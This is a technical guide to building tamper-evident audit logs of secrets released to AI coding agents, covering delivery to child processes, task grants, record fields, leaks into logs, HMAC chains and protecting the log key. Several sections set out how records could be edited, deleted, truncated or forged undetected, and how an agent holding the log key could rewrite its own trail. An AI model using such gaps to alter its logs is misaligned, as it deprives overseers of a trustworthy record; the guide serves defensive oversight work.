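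Separate fields for requested and delivered names would remove the ambiguity. A record written when the command starts, including its process identity, would let a kernel trace supply the rest of the process tree. Version 2.0.0 of the server, which its publisher has since withdrawn, sends commands through `tsafe exec` and uses the `tsafe exec` records, according to tsafe. These records have fields for the target command, the names injected, the required names that were missing, and the environment variables that tsafe removed. They also map each variable to the stored secret it came from, which helps when a command uses a different name for a secret. They have no field for the command's process ID.

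### SHADI and delivery to the final consumer

Inheritance is not a problem if `psql` gets the password and `deploy.sh` never does. SHADI, software for running agents in a restricted environment, takes this approach. Under the rule in its *Security Notes*, a secret must go directly to the last process authorized to use it, without passing through a parent or an environment that unrelated descendants can see.

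SHADI's policies specify what a process may do with a secret. Under `disclose`, the process may read the value. Under `use`, it may perform some narrower operation that depends on the secret without general access to the value. Under `delegate-to-child`, a parent may have SHADI deliver the secret to a particular child program but doesn't receive it itself. SHADI also describes actions for signing and authentication. The implemented route for these rules is `delegate-to-child`, on macOS and Unix systems. In the format of the SHADI policy file, a rule for the deployment would look roughly like this:

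```
"program":  "/srv/app/deploy.sh",
"secret":   "webapp/db_password",
"actions":  ["delegate-to-child"],
"children": ["/usr/bin/psql"]
```

The delivery then takes these steps:

1. SHADI starts the parent and opens a channel that exists only for this launch. The parent receives the channel's address and a nonce, a random value for one-time use.
2. The parent starts the child.
3. The child contacts SHADI's broker through the channel and presents the nonce.
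4. The broker checks the process's identity and executable path, and its SHA-256 hash if the policy includes one.
5. The broker sends the secret to the child and closes the channel.

Even if the helper inherited the address and nonce, it would fail the check in step 4 because it isn't `/usr/bin/psql`. A log of this exchange could name 4313 as the recipient and wouldn't need to record any exposure to 4312 or 4314. SHADI previously passed secrets through an inherited file descriptor. It changed to a channel because a process could pass the check and then switch to another program with `execve` before reading the secret.

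However, the child process must support SHADI's channel. An unmodified `psql` does not, so it would need a wrapper that fetches the password and passes it on. The policy would have to authorize the wrapper, and if the wrapper put the password in an environment variable, the programs `psql` starts could inherit it. A script that runs `psql` twice would also need the password delivered twice.

Checking which program receives a secret doesn't control what the program does with it. In SHADI's example, an agent delegates a GitHub token to `curl`, a general tool for sending web requests. If the agent chooses the arguments, `curl` can send the token to the wrong site even though the broker correctly verified `curl`. SHADI treats this as a separate risk and recommends that a trusted program perform the authenticated action and return only the result. A log should therefore also record the destination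 when it can, such as when requests go through a proxy.

The protection also varies by platform. On Windows, SHADI does not yet support delegated delivery, but it can give a secret directly to the program it launches, through an inherited handle, and can check that program's hash. On Linux, SHADI keeps secrets in an encrypted file, and any process that can read both this file and its password file can decrypt every secret in it. The Linux file lacks the per-application access control of the macOS keychain, so SHADI relies on the sandbox to block access to both files. Starting SHADI from the user's home directory exposes the secrets file in its default location, because the standard sandbox profiles grant access to the working directory. An owner who wants a complete delivery log should check the sandbox's file permissions first.

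SHADI also doesn't establish who an agent is. According to SHADI's *Architecture*, a related project called polis derives each agent's key from a person's key material and the agent's name, and can recompute the key later to confirm the link. This ties the agent to a person, but the broker still has to check the process before the log can tie the agent to process 4313.

### Grants that belong to a task

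Process identity doesn't show on whose behalf a process acted, especially if one agent hands work to another. Bernstein, a program that assigns tasks to agents and starts them, ties access to the task instead. According to Bernstein's *Secrets broker*, the agent receives a short-lived token in place of the real secret. The token lasts 900 seconds by default, and the broker revokes it when the task ends.

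In the optional grant mode, Bernstein's orchestrator issues a signed grant before it starts the agent. The grant contains the task's ID, the secret's name, the audience (where the token is valid), an expiry time and a ceiling on what the holder may do. A digital signature shows which manager authorized it, and an HMAC chain protects the sequence of records. Bernstein uses "grant" for this advance authorization, whereas the broker's own decision comes later, when it accepts the grant and creates a token. Four kinds of record follow the process:

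- `grant_issued`: the orchestrator has authorized the task to obtain the secret.
- `grant_exchanged`: the broker has checked the grant and created a token, whose ID is in the record.
- `grant_refused`: the broker has rejected a grant, for example because the task or secret didn't match.
- `grant_revoked`: the broker has withdrawn the token, on request or at the end of the task.

Suppose the deployment is task t-42 and its grant covers `DB_PASSWORD`. If an agent working on t-43 presents that grant for its own task, the broker refuses and adds the refusal to the chain. An auditor can find out from the chain when t-42 held a valid token, without contacting the broker.

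An auditor can't determine from the chain which process used the token. If `deploy.sh` has the token in its environment, `psql` and the helper inherit it just as they would inherit a password. Expiry and revocation limit how long they can use the token, but a process that has already exchanged it for the real password still has the password after revocation. Bernstein records successful exchanges of a token for the secret in its ordinary program log and reports them to an optional audit callback, so an operator who needs the time of delivery should connect that callback to permanent storage. Combining the token's ID with the caller's attested process identity would connect the task to the process.

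Grants are also off by default, so the broker creates tokens without them unless the operator sets `require_grant: true`. Another setting puts a SPIFFE identity in the grant, but that identifies the issuer, not the process that receives the secret.

When one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, the log also needs to link each authorization to the one before. The grant fields Bernstein lists don't include a parent grant. The delegation token in NL Protocol includes the parent token's ID, the issuer, the receiving agent, the identities in the chain so far, the number of further delegations allowed and a maximum number of uses. If the broker copies the token's ID and its parent's ID into each access record, an auditor can trace a request by the third agent back to the original authorization.

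These formats are not interchangeable. According to a September 2026 Internet-Draft on the IETF's site, no current standard defines how a service can verify that one agent legitimately started another. The draft proposes signed templates for agents and a verifiable chain of the agents each one starts. Because this is still a proposal, an organization that uses several agent systems has to map their task and delegation IDs to one another itself for now.

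## Deciding what each record contains

The delivery entry for `deploy.sh` identifies the process that received `DB_PASSWORD`. An investigator will also want to know who authorized the deployment, which version of the password the script got, and what happened to earlier attempts. NIST's AU-3 requirement, restated in Tarleton State University's *Content of Audit Records*, is a reasonable minimum. Each record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved.

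### A complete record for deploy.sh

Once the broker has started the script, it could write the following record (the values are invented, and the tag is left out):

```
seq            1042
time           2026-12-01T14:03:07.218Z
writer         broker on build-02
session        s-19
correlation    r-5d20
action         deliver
outcome        started
secret         webapp/db_password  version=7
delivery       id=d-81  via=environment  variable=DB_PASSWORD
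               inheritable=yes
recipient      process=4312  boot=7c1e  inode=90233  group=deploy-81
               program=/usr/bin/bash  script=/srv/app/deploy.sh
requester      process=4290  boot=7c1e  inode=90187  user=1001
delegated_by   alice  authorization=a-52
argument       target=production
declared       agent=cursor  reason="deploying release 0.12"
```

The broker raises `seq` by one for each record, so a gap means a record is missing. The count has to continue through the whole log. SecretSpec numbers its records only within one run of the tool, so someone could delete every record of a run without leaving a gap. The broker records the time in UTC, to the millisecond, so a reader can compare it with other machines' logs. If two records have the same time, `seq` shows their order.

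The session number groups all the requests from one run of the agent, while the correlation number identifies a single request across systems. The broker can send the correlation number, `r-5d20`, to Vault in a request header, and administrators can choose which headers Vault records.

If a record lacks a correlation number, an auditor may be unable to check a claim about it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. For one email, the agent's log has neither a correlation number nor a reference to an approval, and the firm has lost the authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao calls the claim undecidable for that email because no surviving record shows whether anyone approved it.

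The record lists two processes because the agent's process, 4290, requested the password and the broker gave it to process 4312. It also names Alice, who delegated the task, separately from the agent. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it.

Alice's name alone is weak evidence that she approved the deployment, so the record also includes her authorization number. In Zhao's case, the agent logged that a user had confirmed another email in its chat window, but the authorization server had no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the firm's claim. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed log format for agents, calls for a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

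Recording the secret's version narrows the search after a leak. If version 6 of a password leaks, the owner can exclude the processes that received only version 7.

The IETF draft *AI-Auth* (2026) requires seven kinds of information in an audit event, including the agent, the user or system it acts for, the authorization decision and a correlation identifier. But Zhao points out that this minimum omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. For example, the argument `target=production` distinguishes a production deployment from one to a test server. The broker should record these few arguments and leave out the rest of the command line, which may contain secrets.

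The agent declares the reason, and a short one is enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* records the proposed action and deliberately excludes the model's reasoning. If Alice gave a reason for approving the deployment, the log should include that too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues for recording approvals and their rationales alongside technical events, instead of leaving them in email threads.

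### Denied and failed requests

Suppose the agent first requested the database administrator's password, then misspelled the script's name, and only then got the deployment to start. The log would contain five records, shortened here:

```
1038  decide   denied    webapp/db_admin     rule=no-admin
1039  decide   granted   webapp/db_password  version=7
1040  deliver  failed    webapp/db_password  error=program_missing
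1041  decide   granted   webapp/db_password  version=7
1042  deliver  started   webapp/db_password  version=7  process=4312
```

Record 1038 has a requester but no recipient, because the broker refused the request and never started a process. It also includes the rule that caused the refusal. A series of denials may mean that an agent is trying names at random, or that somebody set its permissions too tightly, and the rule helps the owner tell which. Record 1040 shows that the first grant didn't expose the password to anything.

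The broker records each decision in the log before it releases the secret. If it crashes during a delivery, the log ends with a grant, and the reader has to assume a process may have received the secret.

A refused request can contain a secret, for example if an agent mistakenly sends a password in place of a secret's name. If the broker has no secret with the requested name, it should record `unknown` instead of the text it received.

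### The NL Protocol's record format

The NL Protocol draft of February 2026 requires 13 fields in every record. For this deployment they could look as follows:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `entry_id` | A globally unique identifier | A UUID |
| `sequence` | A number that rises by one | 1042 |
| `timestamp` | UTC time in milliseconds | 2026-12-01T14:03:07.218Z |
| `nl_version` | Version of the format | 1.0 |
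| `platform` | The system that wrote the record | webapp-broker |
| `agent` | The agent's address, organization and session | `nl://example.com/deploy-agent/1.0`, org_example, s-19 |
| `delegated_by` | The person or agent who authorized the action | human:alice@example.com |
| `action` | One of 13 types, such as `exec`, `list` or `rotate` | exec |
| `target` | The secret or other resource concerned | webapp/db_password |
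| `result` | `success`, `denied`, `blocked`, `error` or `timeout` | success |
| `secrets_used` | Names of the secrets involved | webapp/db_password |
| `correlation_id` | A number shared across systems | r-5d20 |
| `chain` | Hashes that link the records, with an optional HMAC tag | Two hashes and a tag |

Optional fields include a free-text `detail`, the duration, an error code and the ID of the rule that blocked a request. The format has no fields for process identity, the secret's version or the reason for access. An implementer can put all three in the optional `metadata` object. The draft's hash doesn't cover `metadata`, so the HMAC tag needs to cover it separately.

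Two quirks in the draft complicate searches. First, it uses "blocked" as both an action and a result. In its example of a blocked command, both fields contain "blocked", so only the free text shows what the agent tried to do. Its example of a denied request is clearer because it records the action as `exec` and the result as `denied`. Second, when a command uses two secrets, the example puts both names in `target`, separated by a comma. An exact search of that field for one name would miss the record, so `secrets_used` is the better field to search.

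The draft bans four kinds of content from every field:

- secret values in any encoding, including weak hashes
- passwords, tokens, API keys, certificates and private keys
- parts of a secret, such as its first or last characters
- data that someone could use to reconstruct a secret or find it by brute force, meaning by trying every possibility.

The software has to scan each record before storing it, replace any secret it finds with `[REDACTED]` and log a security incident. Implementers should treat this scan as mandatory, as the draft's main text does, although the draft's conformance table only recommends it. The scanner can look for values the broker holds and common encodings of them, but it may miss a password that the agent found in a file.

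### How values leak into the log

Operators often copy logs to central systems, where more people can read them than can read the secret store. NL Protocol describes a log containing a secret as worse than no log, because it becomes a lasting, searchable copy of the secret. Deleting the value later would also break the log's append-only rule, so the owner has to replace the secret.

Command lines can put secrets in the log. A database client may accept an address that contains the password, and a broker that logs the finished command logs the password too. SecretSpec avoids this by recording only the program's name. NL Protocol's examples record the command before the broker fills in the secret, with a placeholder such as `{{nl:database/DB_PASSWORD}}`. This keeps more detail, but the log will still include any password the agent typed directly into the command. SecretSpec also removes credentials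 from the recorded address of the store that supplied a secret.

Error messages are harder to control because they often repeat the input that caused the error. HashiCorp's *Vault May Expose Sensitive Information in Error Logs When Processing Malformed Data* (2025) describes a flaw in Vault's key-value store. If a client sent a secret in malformed JSON, Vault produced a type error containing the secret and wrote the error to the audit log. Normal use of the web interface and command line didn't trigger the flaw, which affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.19.2. HashiCorp fixed it in 1.19.3, but GitLab's *OpenBao Inserts Sensitive Information into Log File when processing malformed data* reports a separate leak of this kind in Vault 1.19.5 and in OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault. A broker can avoid the problem by logging a fixed code, such as `program_missing`, instead of the message.

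Masking can also miss secrets. According to HashiCorp's *Vault Leaks Client Token and Token Accessor in Audit Devices* (2024), an update accidentally removed the code that masked clients' tokens, so Vault wrote them to the audit log in plain text. According to GitLab's advisory on CVE-2025-62705 (2025), OpenBao failed to mask values that a component returned as arrays of bytes instead of strings. Vault deliberately leaves integers unmasked, so a PIN of 4821 appears in the log unless the client sends it as the string "4821".

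These failures are possible because the software starts with a whole request or response and then has to hide the sensitive parts. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* recommends logging explicitly selected fields, not whole objects or full payloads. For `deploy.sh`, the broker would build the record from the fields shown above and never copy the agent's request into it. The owner can test this by sending a recognizable dummy secret through the broker in both valid and malformed requests, then searching the log for it.

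The reason field is still a risk because the agent can write anything in it, including a password. According to the documentation for a Go logging package on pkg.go.dev, the package's reason field must not contain secrets or raw error responses. A broker can enforce part of such a rule by limiting the field's length and scanning it for known secrets.

### Storing a keyed hash of a value

Vault's audit devices replace most strings in requests and responses, including secret values, with an HMAC-SHA256 of the string. If someone finds a database password on a public website, an investigator can submit it to the endpoint described in HashiCorp's */sys/audit-hash*, which returns the HMAC that Vault would have written, and then search the log for that HMAC. A match shows that the password appeared in a particular request or response, even though the log never contained it in readable form.

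An HMAC that masks a secret value covers only that value, whereas the tag on a log record protects the whole record. If somebody alters the secret's path in a Vault entry, the masked password beside it stays the same and doesn't reveal the change. Masking and tagging need different keys because anyone with the masking key can test guesses at the secrets, and a verifier checking tags doesn't need that ability.

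The NL draft takes a stricter position and prohibits hashes that someone could reverse or brute-force. Its concern is justified for short secrets if the masking key leaks. Suppose an attacker has both the log and the key, and can compute ten billion HMACs a second, roughly what a fast graphics card might manage. The attacker tries each possible value until its HMAC matches the one in the log:

| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
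|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10^4 = 10,000 | One millionth of a second |
| Eight random letters and digits | 62^8, about 2.2 × 10^14 | About six hours |
| Random 128-bit token | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^21 years |

A billion such cards would still take about a trillion years to guess the token. Passwords that people choose are usually weaker than random ones of the same length, because an attacker can try common words and patterns first.

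An attacker without the key can't test guesses against the log directly. But if they have access to Vault's hashing endpoint, they could submit all 10,000 four-digit PINs and compare the hashes with the log, so administrators should restrict access to the endpoint. Equal values also produce equal hashes under the same key, so any reader of the log can see when two systems share a password.

Version 4 of the verification standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, bars credentials from logs but allows session tokens in hashed form. This is sensible because software normally generates session tokens at random, while many passwords are guessable.

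For the broker's log, a version number is usually better than a hash. If the broker keeps old versions of its secrets, the owner can compare the leaked password with them, find that it was version 6 and search the log for that version. The log then contains no password hash against which an attacker could test guesses. A keyed hash is more useful for random tokens that a server creates on request and doesn't keep, because there is no stored copy to compare with a leaked token. However, matching a token to its hash requires the original key. If an administrator disables a Vault audit device, Vault can no longer compute matching hashes for the old entries, and re-enabling the device creates a new key.

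nr-vault's *ADR-006* (2026), a design document for a secret store in the TYPO3 website system, takes another approach and records a checksum of the value before and after each change. A checksum without a key would be worse than Vault's masking, because anyone who could read the log could find a PIN.

### What names and reasons reveal

A log that omits secret values is still sensitive. A path such as `production/stripe/payout_key` shows which payment company a firm uses and which key would be worth stealing. A path named after a customer or a planned acquisition may reveal a confidential relationship. The number of accesses shows which secrets matter most, and denied requests show which secrets a process isn't permitted to access.

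secretctl hashes the names of secrets in its records. But names are often predictable, so without a key the hash offers little protection against someone who tries `DB_PASSWORD` and other common names. It also makes the log harder for its rightful readers to use.

The reason recorded for an access can disclose even more. nr-vault's *Security* includes a sample command for emergency access with the reason "INC-4711 rotate leaked deploy key". nr-vault stores the reason word for word, so everyone who can read that record learns that a deployment key has leaked. The company recommends citing an incident or ticket. Here "INC-4711" would be enough, with the details in a ticket that fewer people can open.

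Incident investigators need the whole log, while a development team usually needs only the records for its own secrets. nr-vault has separate permissions for viewing and exporting the log, which is useful because nr-vault's access rules no longer protect a file once it is exported. NL Protocol bars agents from querying their own records, since an agent could learn from them which actions go unrecorded. This rule works only if the agent also can't read the log file directly.

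## Computing the HMAC chain

Once the broker has assembled a record, it computes a tag that ties the record to everything before it:

```
T(i) = HMAC(K, i, R(i), T(i-1))
```

*K* is the log key, R(i) is record i, and T(i-1) is the previous record's tag. The broker first encodes i, R(i) and T(i-1) as one string of bytes. It uses a canonical encoding, in which two records produce the same bytes if and only if they are equal. The first record has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes replace the previous tag.

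*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an agent governance system that uses an HMAC chain, and credits the construction to Bellare and Yee (1997) and Schneier and Kelsey (1998).

### Appending and checking

To append a record, the broker takes these steps:

1. Lock the log so that no other program can append to it.
2. Read the number and tag of the last record.
3. Add one to the number and put it in the new record's `seq` field.
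4. Encode the record and the previous tag, and compute the HMAC with the log key.
5. Write the record and its tag as one line.
6. Release the lock.

To check the log, a verifier with the key starts from the zero bytes and works through the file:

1. Check that the record's number is one more than the last.
2. Encode the record and the previous tag in the same way, and compute the HMAC.
3. Compare the result with the stored tag, and report any difference.
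4. Carry the stored tag forward to the next record.

A log can start a new file every day without starting a new chain. In Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, the first record of each day covers the last tag of the day before.

Bernstein also stores the previous tag in every record, which lets its verifier distinguish two errors. An "HMAC mismatch" means that a record's contents don't match its tag, usually because of an edit. A "prev_hmac mismatch" means that the record originally followed a different one, usually because of a deletion or reordering. A verifier that uses stored copies has to compare each one with the tag on the line above. If it only fed the copy into the HMAC, the records left after a deletion would still pass.

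### What each change breaks

The deployment of `deploy.sh` left these three records, among others. The first is the failed attempt with the misspelled script name.

```
R1040  deliver  failed   webapp/db_password  error=program_missing
R1041  decide   granted  webapp/db_password  version=7
R1042  deliver  started  webapp/db_password  version=7  process=4312

T1040 = HMAC(K, 1040, R1040, T1039)
T1041 = HMAC(K, 1041, R1041, T1040)
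T1042 = HMAC(K, 1042, R1042, T1041)
```

Now suppose that someone without the key changes the file. The verifier runs into trouble at these points:

| Change | What the verifier computes | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit: record 1041 now has version 6 | HMAC(K, 1041, edited record, T1040) | No match with T1041 |
| Deletion: record 1041 is missing | HMAC(K, 1042, R1042, T1040) | No match with T1042, and a gap in the numbers |
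| Swap: 1042 now comes before 1041 | HMAC(K, 1042, R1042, T1040), then HMAC(K, 1041, R1041, T1042) | No match for either record, and numbers out of order |
| Insertion: a false record X with an invented tag TX follows 1040 | HMAC(K, 1041, X, T1040), then HMAC(K, 1041, R1041, TX) | No match for X or for the genuine 1041, and a repeated number |

Renumbering the remaining records doesn't hide a deletion, because each tag also covers its record's number. Copying a genuine record and its tag to another place in the log also fails, because the tag was computed over the preceding record's tag, which is different in the new position.

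Bernstein states that an edit invalidates every later HMAC. That is true if the verifier uses each tag it recomputes to check the next record. If it uses the stored tags instead, as in the steps above, the edit to record 1041 causes a mismatch only at that record. Both methods detect the edit, but using the stored tags is more useful to an investigator because it shows which record changed and that the later ones are intact.

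If someone removes record 1042 while it is the newest, the chain alone doesn't reveal the removal, because records 1040 and 1041 still match their tags. Detecting the removal requires a checkpoint, a separate statement of the log's length at a given time.

### Why a plain hash chain isn't enough

A log can also chain its records with SHA-256 and no key:

```
H(i) = SHA-256(i, R(i), H(i-1))
```

A plain hash chain catches accidental damage and careless edits. But someone who changes record 1041 can recompute its hash, then the hash of each later record in turn. A laptop can do this for a million short records in a few seconds at most. The resulting log is consistent, so a verifier who has only the file can't distinguish it from the original. With HMAC, the same person can't compute a valid value for the changed record without the key.

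The NL Protocol draft acknowledges that an attacker could recalculate the log's hashes and lists three defenses: the optional HMAC tags, checkpoints kept outside the log, and checking for gaps in the sequence numbers. Checking for gaps doesn't detect this attack, because someone who recalculates the hashes can also renumber the records.

The draft's verification procedure also checks a record's HMAC only "if HMAC is present", so a rewritten log with no HMAC tags would pass. The fix is to configure the verifier with a list of the logs that must have tags and to treat a missing tag in those logs as a failure.

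A plain hash chain has the advantage that anyone can check it without a secret key. It can be good evidence when the reader has a trustworthy copy of a recent hash from another source.

### Why an altered record needs a new valid tag

The table above covers four changes, but a forger might combine them or think of others. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, prove a general result for a system that supervises long-running agents and chains the agents' memory with the formula used here. The proof is by contradiction:

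1. Suppose that someone without the key alters the log and the verifier accepts it.
2. Compare the altered log with the original from the beginning, and stop at the first record that differs. Call its number j.
3. All earlier records are the same in both logs. HMAC gives the same output for the same input, so the tag before record j is also the same.
4. The verifier accepted the altered record j, so its stored tag must equal HMAC(K, j, altered record, T(j-1)).
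5. The broker never computed a tag for that input, because it used the number j only once, for a different record. The forger has therefore produced a valid tag for a new message, which is exactly what HMAC is designed to prevent.

The argument applies to every edit, insertion and reordering, and to any deletion that leaves a later record in place. It doesn't apply when someone removes only the newest records, because the remaining records all match the original. Wu and colleagues handle that case with checkpoints, but records written after the last checkpoint remain unprotected.

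The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing valid tags for messages of their own choice. This stronger condition is appropriate here, because an agent chooses part of each record, such as the reason, and may be able to read the resulting tag.
- The agent and anyone who supplies it with untrusted input have no access to the log key.
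- Different records always give different bytes when encoded.
- All tags have the same length, so the encoded record and the previous tag can't run into each other.
- For truncation, the checkpoints themselves are append-only.

Step 5 also relies on the broker having tagged only one record for each number under that key. This condition fails if two programs append to the log at the same time.

The proof gives a slightly weaker guarantee for a long log than for a single tag, because it relies on guessing in advance which record will be the first to differ. With n records, the guess is right with probability at least 1/n. For a million records, this lowers HMAC's guaranteed strength from 128 bits to about 108, and forgery remains infeasible.

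### A test with five kinds of tampering

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested an implementation of such a chain. The log in question records people's decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. Fernandez created logs of ten records each and altered them in five ways:

- change a field in a middle record
- delete the middle record
- swap the first two records
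- replace a tag with random characters
- replace the first record's tag with a forged one, and copy the forgery into the next record's "previous tag" field so that the two appear to connect.

In 100 runs of each kind of tampering, the verifier detected all 500 alterations. The last kind looks the most convincing because the link between the two records appears intact, but the verifier rejected it at the first record, whose forged tag didn't match its contents.

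Given the proof, correct code would almost certainly have produced this result, so the test is mainly a check for programming errors. It is useful for that, but none of the five strategies removed the newest records, a change the chain alone would not have detected. The edits also changed only one field, a measurement called `D_hat`, so the test couldn't have revealed whether the tag left out another field.

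### Fields that the tag doesn't cover

The hash in NL Protocol covers the sequence number, time, agent address, action, target, result and previous hash, but not `secrets_used`, `delegated_by`, the session, the correlation number or the optional fields. The HMAC doesn't cover those fields either, because its only input is this hash.

In the NL version of the `deploy.sh` record, someone could therefore replace Alice's name in `delegated_by` with another person's, and both the hash and the HMAC would still match. The omission of `secrets_used` is worse, because someone could change `webapp/db_password` in that field to another name and the record would still pass. An owner who later searched the field for everything that received the database password wouldn't find the deployment.

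The remedy is to compute the tag over the whole record except the tag itself, as Bernstein does. The tag then also covers any field a developer adds later. For logs already written in the NL format, a reader can compare `secrets_used` with `target`, which the hash does cover and which usually contains the same names, but this gives partial protection at best.

An HMAC tag can also cover every expected field and still let someone add others undetected. Authy, a command-line secret store for AI agents, has had an HMAC-chained log since its first release in February 2026. In version 0.5.0, the tag covers all six of the record's data fields. But the code that loads the log ignores any field it doesn't recognize, so a line with an extra field such as `approved_by` would still pass verification. Authy would never use that field, but a person or another program reading the file might trust it, so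 a verifier should reject unknown fields.

A simple test finds both problems. It copies a log, then changes one field, runs the verifier and restores the field, repeating this for every field. It then adds a field that doesn't belong and runs the verifier again. Verification should fail every time.

### Encodings that two records can share

A tag can cover every field and still fail to distinguish two records. Authy 0.5.0 joins the values with vertical bars before it computes the HMAC. It puts the secret's name and the detail text in quotation marks and escapes special characters in them, but it inserts the operation, the actor and the outcome as they are. Suppose that an actor's name or an outcome could contain a bar (the values here are invented):

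```
actor=deploy          outcome=denied|retry   gives  deploy|denied|retry
actor=deploy|denied   outcome=retry          gives  deploy|denied|retry
```

The two records differ but produce the same bytes, so one tag is valid for both. The risk depends on which characters the tool allows in those values. The NL Protocol draft separates values with line breaks, which causes the same problem if a target's name can contain one. Writing each value's length in front of it prevents this, as does using a format such as JSON, which puts text in quotation marks and escapes any quotation marks inside it.

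A program can write the same JSON record in several ways. It can reorder the fields, add spaces, or write 4312 as 4312.0. If the verifier encodes a record differently from the broker, it reports tampering that didn't happen. Bernstein sorts the fields by name with Python's standard JSON function, so a verifier in another language has to match Python's spacing and treatment of accented letters exactly.

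Fernandez avoids this by using RFC 8785, a standard for canonical JSON. It sorts field names, removes optional spaces, and specifies one way to write each number and one way to encode text as bytes.

RFC 8785 treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which represent every whole number exactly only up to 2^53. The inode ID that identifies a process in the delivery record is a 64-bit whole number and can be larger, so two different processes could have the same encoded ID. Storing the ID as text prevents this.

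Quadri describes a further ambiguity involving types. A program may hold a time as a special date object, which JSON doesn't support. A common shortcut in Python converts such objects to text, so the date object and a piece of text with the same characters give the same bytes. Someone could swap one for the other without breaking the chain. KYA, the governance system in the paper, wraps the object together with its type:

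```
{"__t__": "datetime", "v": "2026-12-01T14:03:07.218Z"}
```

The fix took about 15 lines of code. A program that adopts it should reserve the name `__t__` so that an ordinary record can't contain something that looks like a wrapped date.

When the log is a plain file, it is simpler for the broker to encode each record once, compute the tag over those exact bytes and store them unchanged. The verifier checks the stored bytes before interpreting them, so it never has to encode the record again. This works only if every copy preserves the bytes. A database that splits records into columns usually doesn't, so a log stored that way needs a canonical encoding.

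### When two commands start at once

Agents often run several commands in parallel, and each may need a secret. In version 0.5.0, Authy's append function reads the last tag from the file, computes the new one and adds a line to the end, all without a lock. If two launches overlap, the following can happen:

```
launch A   reads the last tag, T
launch B   reads the last tag, T
launch A   writes record A with a tag that covers T
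launch B   writes record B with a tag that covers T
```

Both records reach the file, but the chain forks because A and B are both linked to the same previous record. B's HMAC doesn't cover A's tag, so the verifier reports a broken chain even though nobody has tampered with the log. Such an overlap becomes more likely as the log grows, because the function reads the entire file to find the last tag.

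Authy's verifier stops at the first mismatch, so it checks nothing after the false alarm at record B, and real tampering later in the log would go unreported. The chain also no longer protects record A. If somebody deletes that line, B directly follows the record its HMAC covers, and the whole log passes verification. An administrator who deleted A to clear the false alarm would erase the record of a real access to a secret.

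A verifier with the key can recognize a fork. When record B fails, the verifier recomputes B's tag using the tag before record A. If the result matches B's stored tag, a program with the key wrote both records, and overlapping launches are the likely cause. The administrator should keep both lines and record the finding. Forks are easier to recognize in logs that store the previous tag, since the two records contain the same value in that field.

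A lock prevents this if the broker holds it from before it reads the last tag until after it writes the new record. Locking only the write isn't enough, because both launches could already have read the same tag. Fernandez tested a lock with 16 threads (parallel strands of work inside one program) that each wrote 50 records, and all 800 records passed verification. However, that lock works only within one process. Two launches of a command-line tool are separate processes, so they need a lock that the operating system enforces, for example on the log file. Alternatively, one long-running broker can do all the writing.

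If the log is in a database, the right lock depends on the product. Quadri describes three arrangements in KYA:

- In PostgreSQL, the writer takes a lock whose name comes from the chain's identifiers. This works even for an empty chain.
- In MySQL, the writer locks the chain's last record.
- SQLite and DuckDB lack suitable row locks, so KYA allows only one writing process per chain unless the operator adds an external lock.

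In a load test with PostgreSQL, 20 workers performed about 1,800 operations a second, and every chain passed verification afterwards. Each worker ran at roughly two-thirds of the speed it would have reached alone. The lock would not noticeably slow a broker that releases a few secrets a minute.

Authy's documentation for version 0.7.0 still says that "any modification is detectable". Before relying on that version or a later one, a user should check that the append function uses a lock. Launching 20 commands at once and then running the verifier is a quick additional test, although it may pass only because no two launches overlapped.

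### One chain or many

Giving each session its own chain also reduces waiting, because parallel sessions never wait for each other. Programs within the same session still need a lock. KYA keeps a separate chain for each customer and each run of an agent, and tsafe describes the HMAC links in its log as "session-local". Quadri adds that damage to one customer's chain doesn't affect another's, and that an operator can delete one customer's old records without touching the rest.

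If each session has its own chain, a whole session can disappear unnoticed because no other chain refers to it. A small main chain can make the loss detectable by recording when each session starts and, when it ends, the number and tag of its last entry.

The other problem arises if the chains share a key. Suppose sessions 12 and 19 each begin with record 1 and the same zero bytes. If someone replaces the file for session 19 with a copy of the file for session 12, every tag in it is valid. The proof by Wu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the broker has tagged two different records with the number 1. The remedy is to include the session's ID in the data each record's tag covers, and have the verifier check that it matches the session the file is supposed to describe.

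Separate chains also don't show the order of events across sessions. If one agent changes the database password while another is deploying, the reader can only use timestamps to tell which happened first. For a broker on a single machine, one chain with a proper lock is simpler, and it puts every grant and delivery in a single order.

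## Keeping the log key out of the agent's reach

The chain protects the log only against programs that don't have the log key. A program with the key could change the process number in record 1042, then recompute that record's tag and every later one, and the verifier would accept the result. So the log key has to be somewhere the agent and the commands it starts can't read or use it.

### A key file that only its owner can read

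A common place for the key is a file with mode 0600, which only the file's owner can read or change. This keeps out other users of the machine, but Linux grants access according to the account a process runs under, not the program. If the broker and the agent both run as the developer, the agent can read the key file, and so can `deploy.sh`, `psql` and the helper.

Bernstein keeps its key outside the log directory, by default in `~/.local/state/bernstein/audit.key`, and, except on Windows, won't start if other users can read the file. This is meant to prevent anyone who can write to the log from also reading the key. It works for an agent in a container that holds only the project's files, but not for one with the developer's full account, because the developer owns both locations.

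An environment variable is a worse place to keep the log key. Audex, a tool with a keystore and an HMAC-chained log, looks for its log key in `AUDEX_HMAC_KEY`. If a developer sets that variable in a shell and then starts the agent from it, the agent and its child processes normally inherit the log key, as they would `DB_PASSWORD`.

### Moving the key to another account, machine or chip

On a single machine, the simplest remedy is to run the broker as a background service under its own account, which owns both the key file and the log. The agent requests a secret over a Unix socket, and the broker builds the record from its own decision and the details the kernel supplies. The broker should never accept a finished record from the agent and tag it, because the tag would then authenticate whatever the agent wrote.

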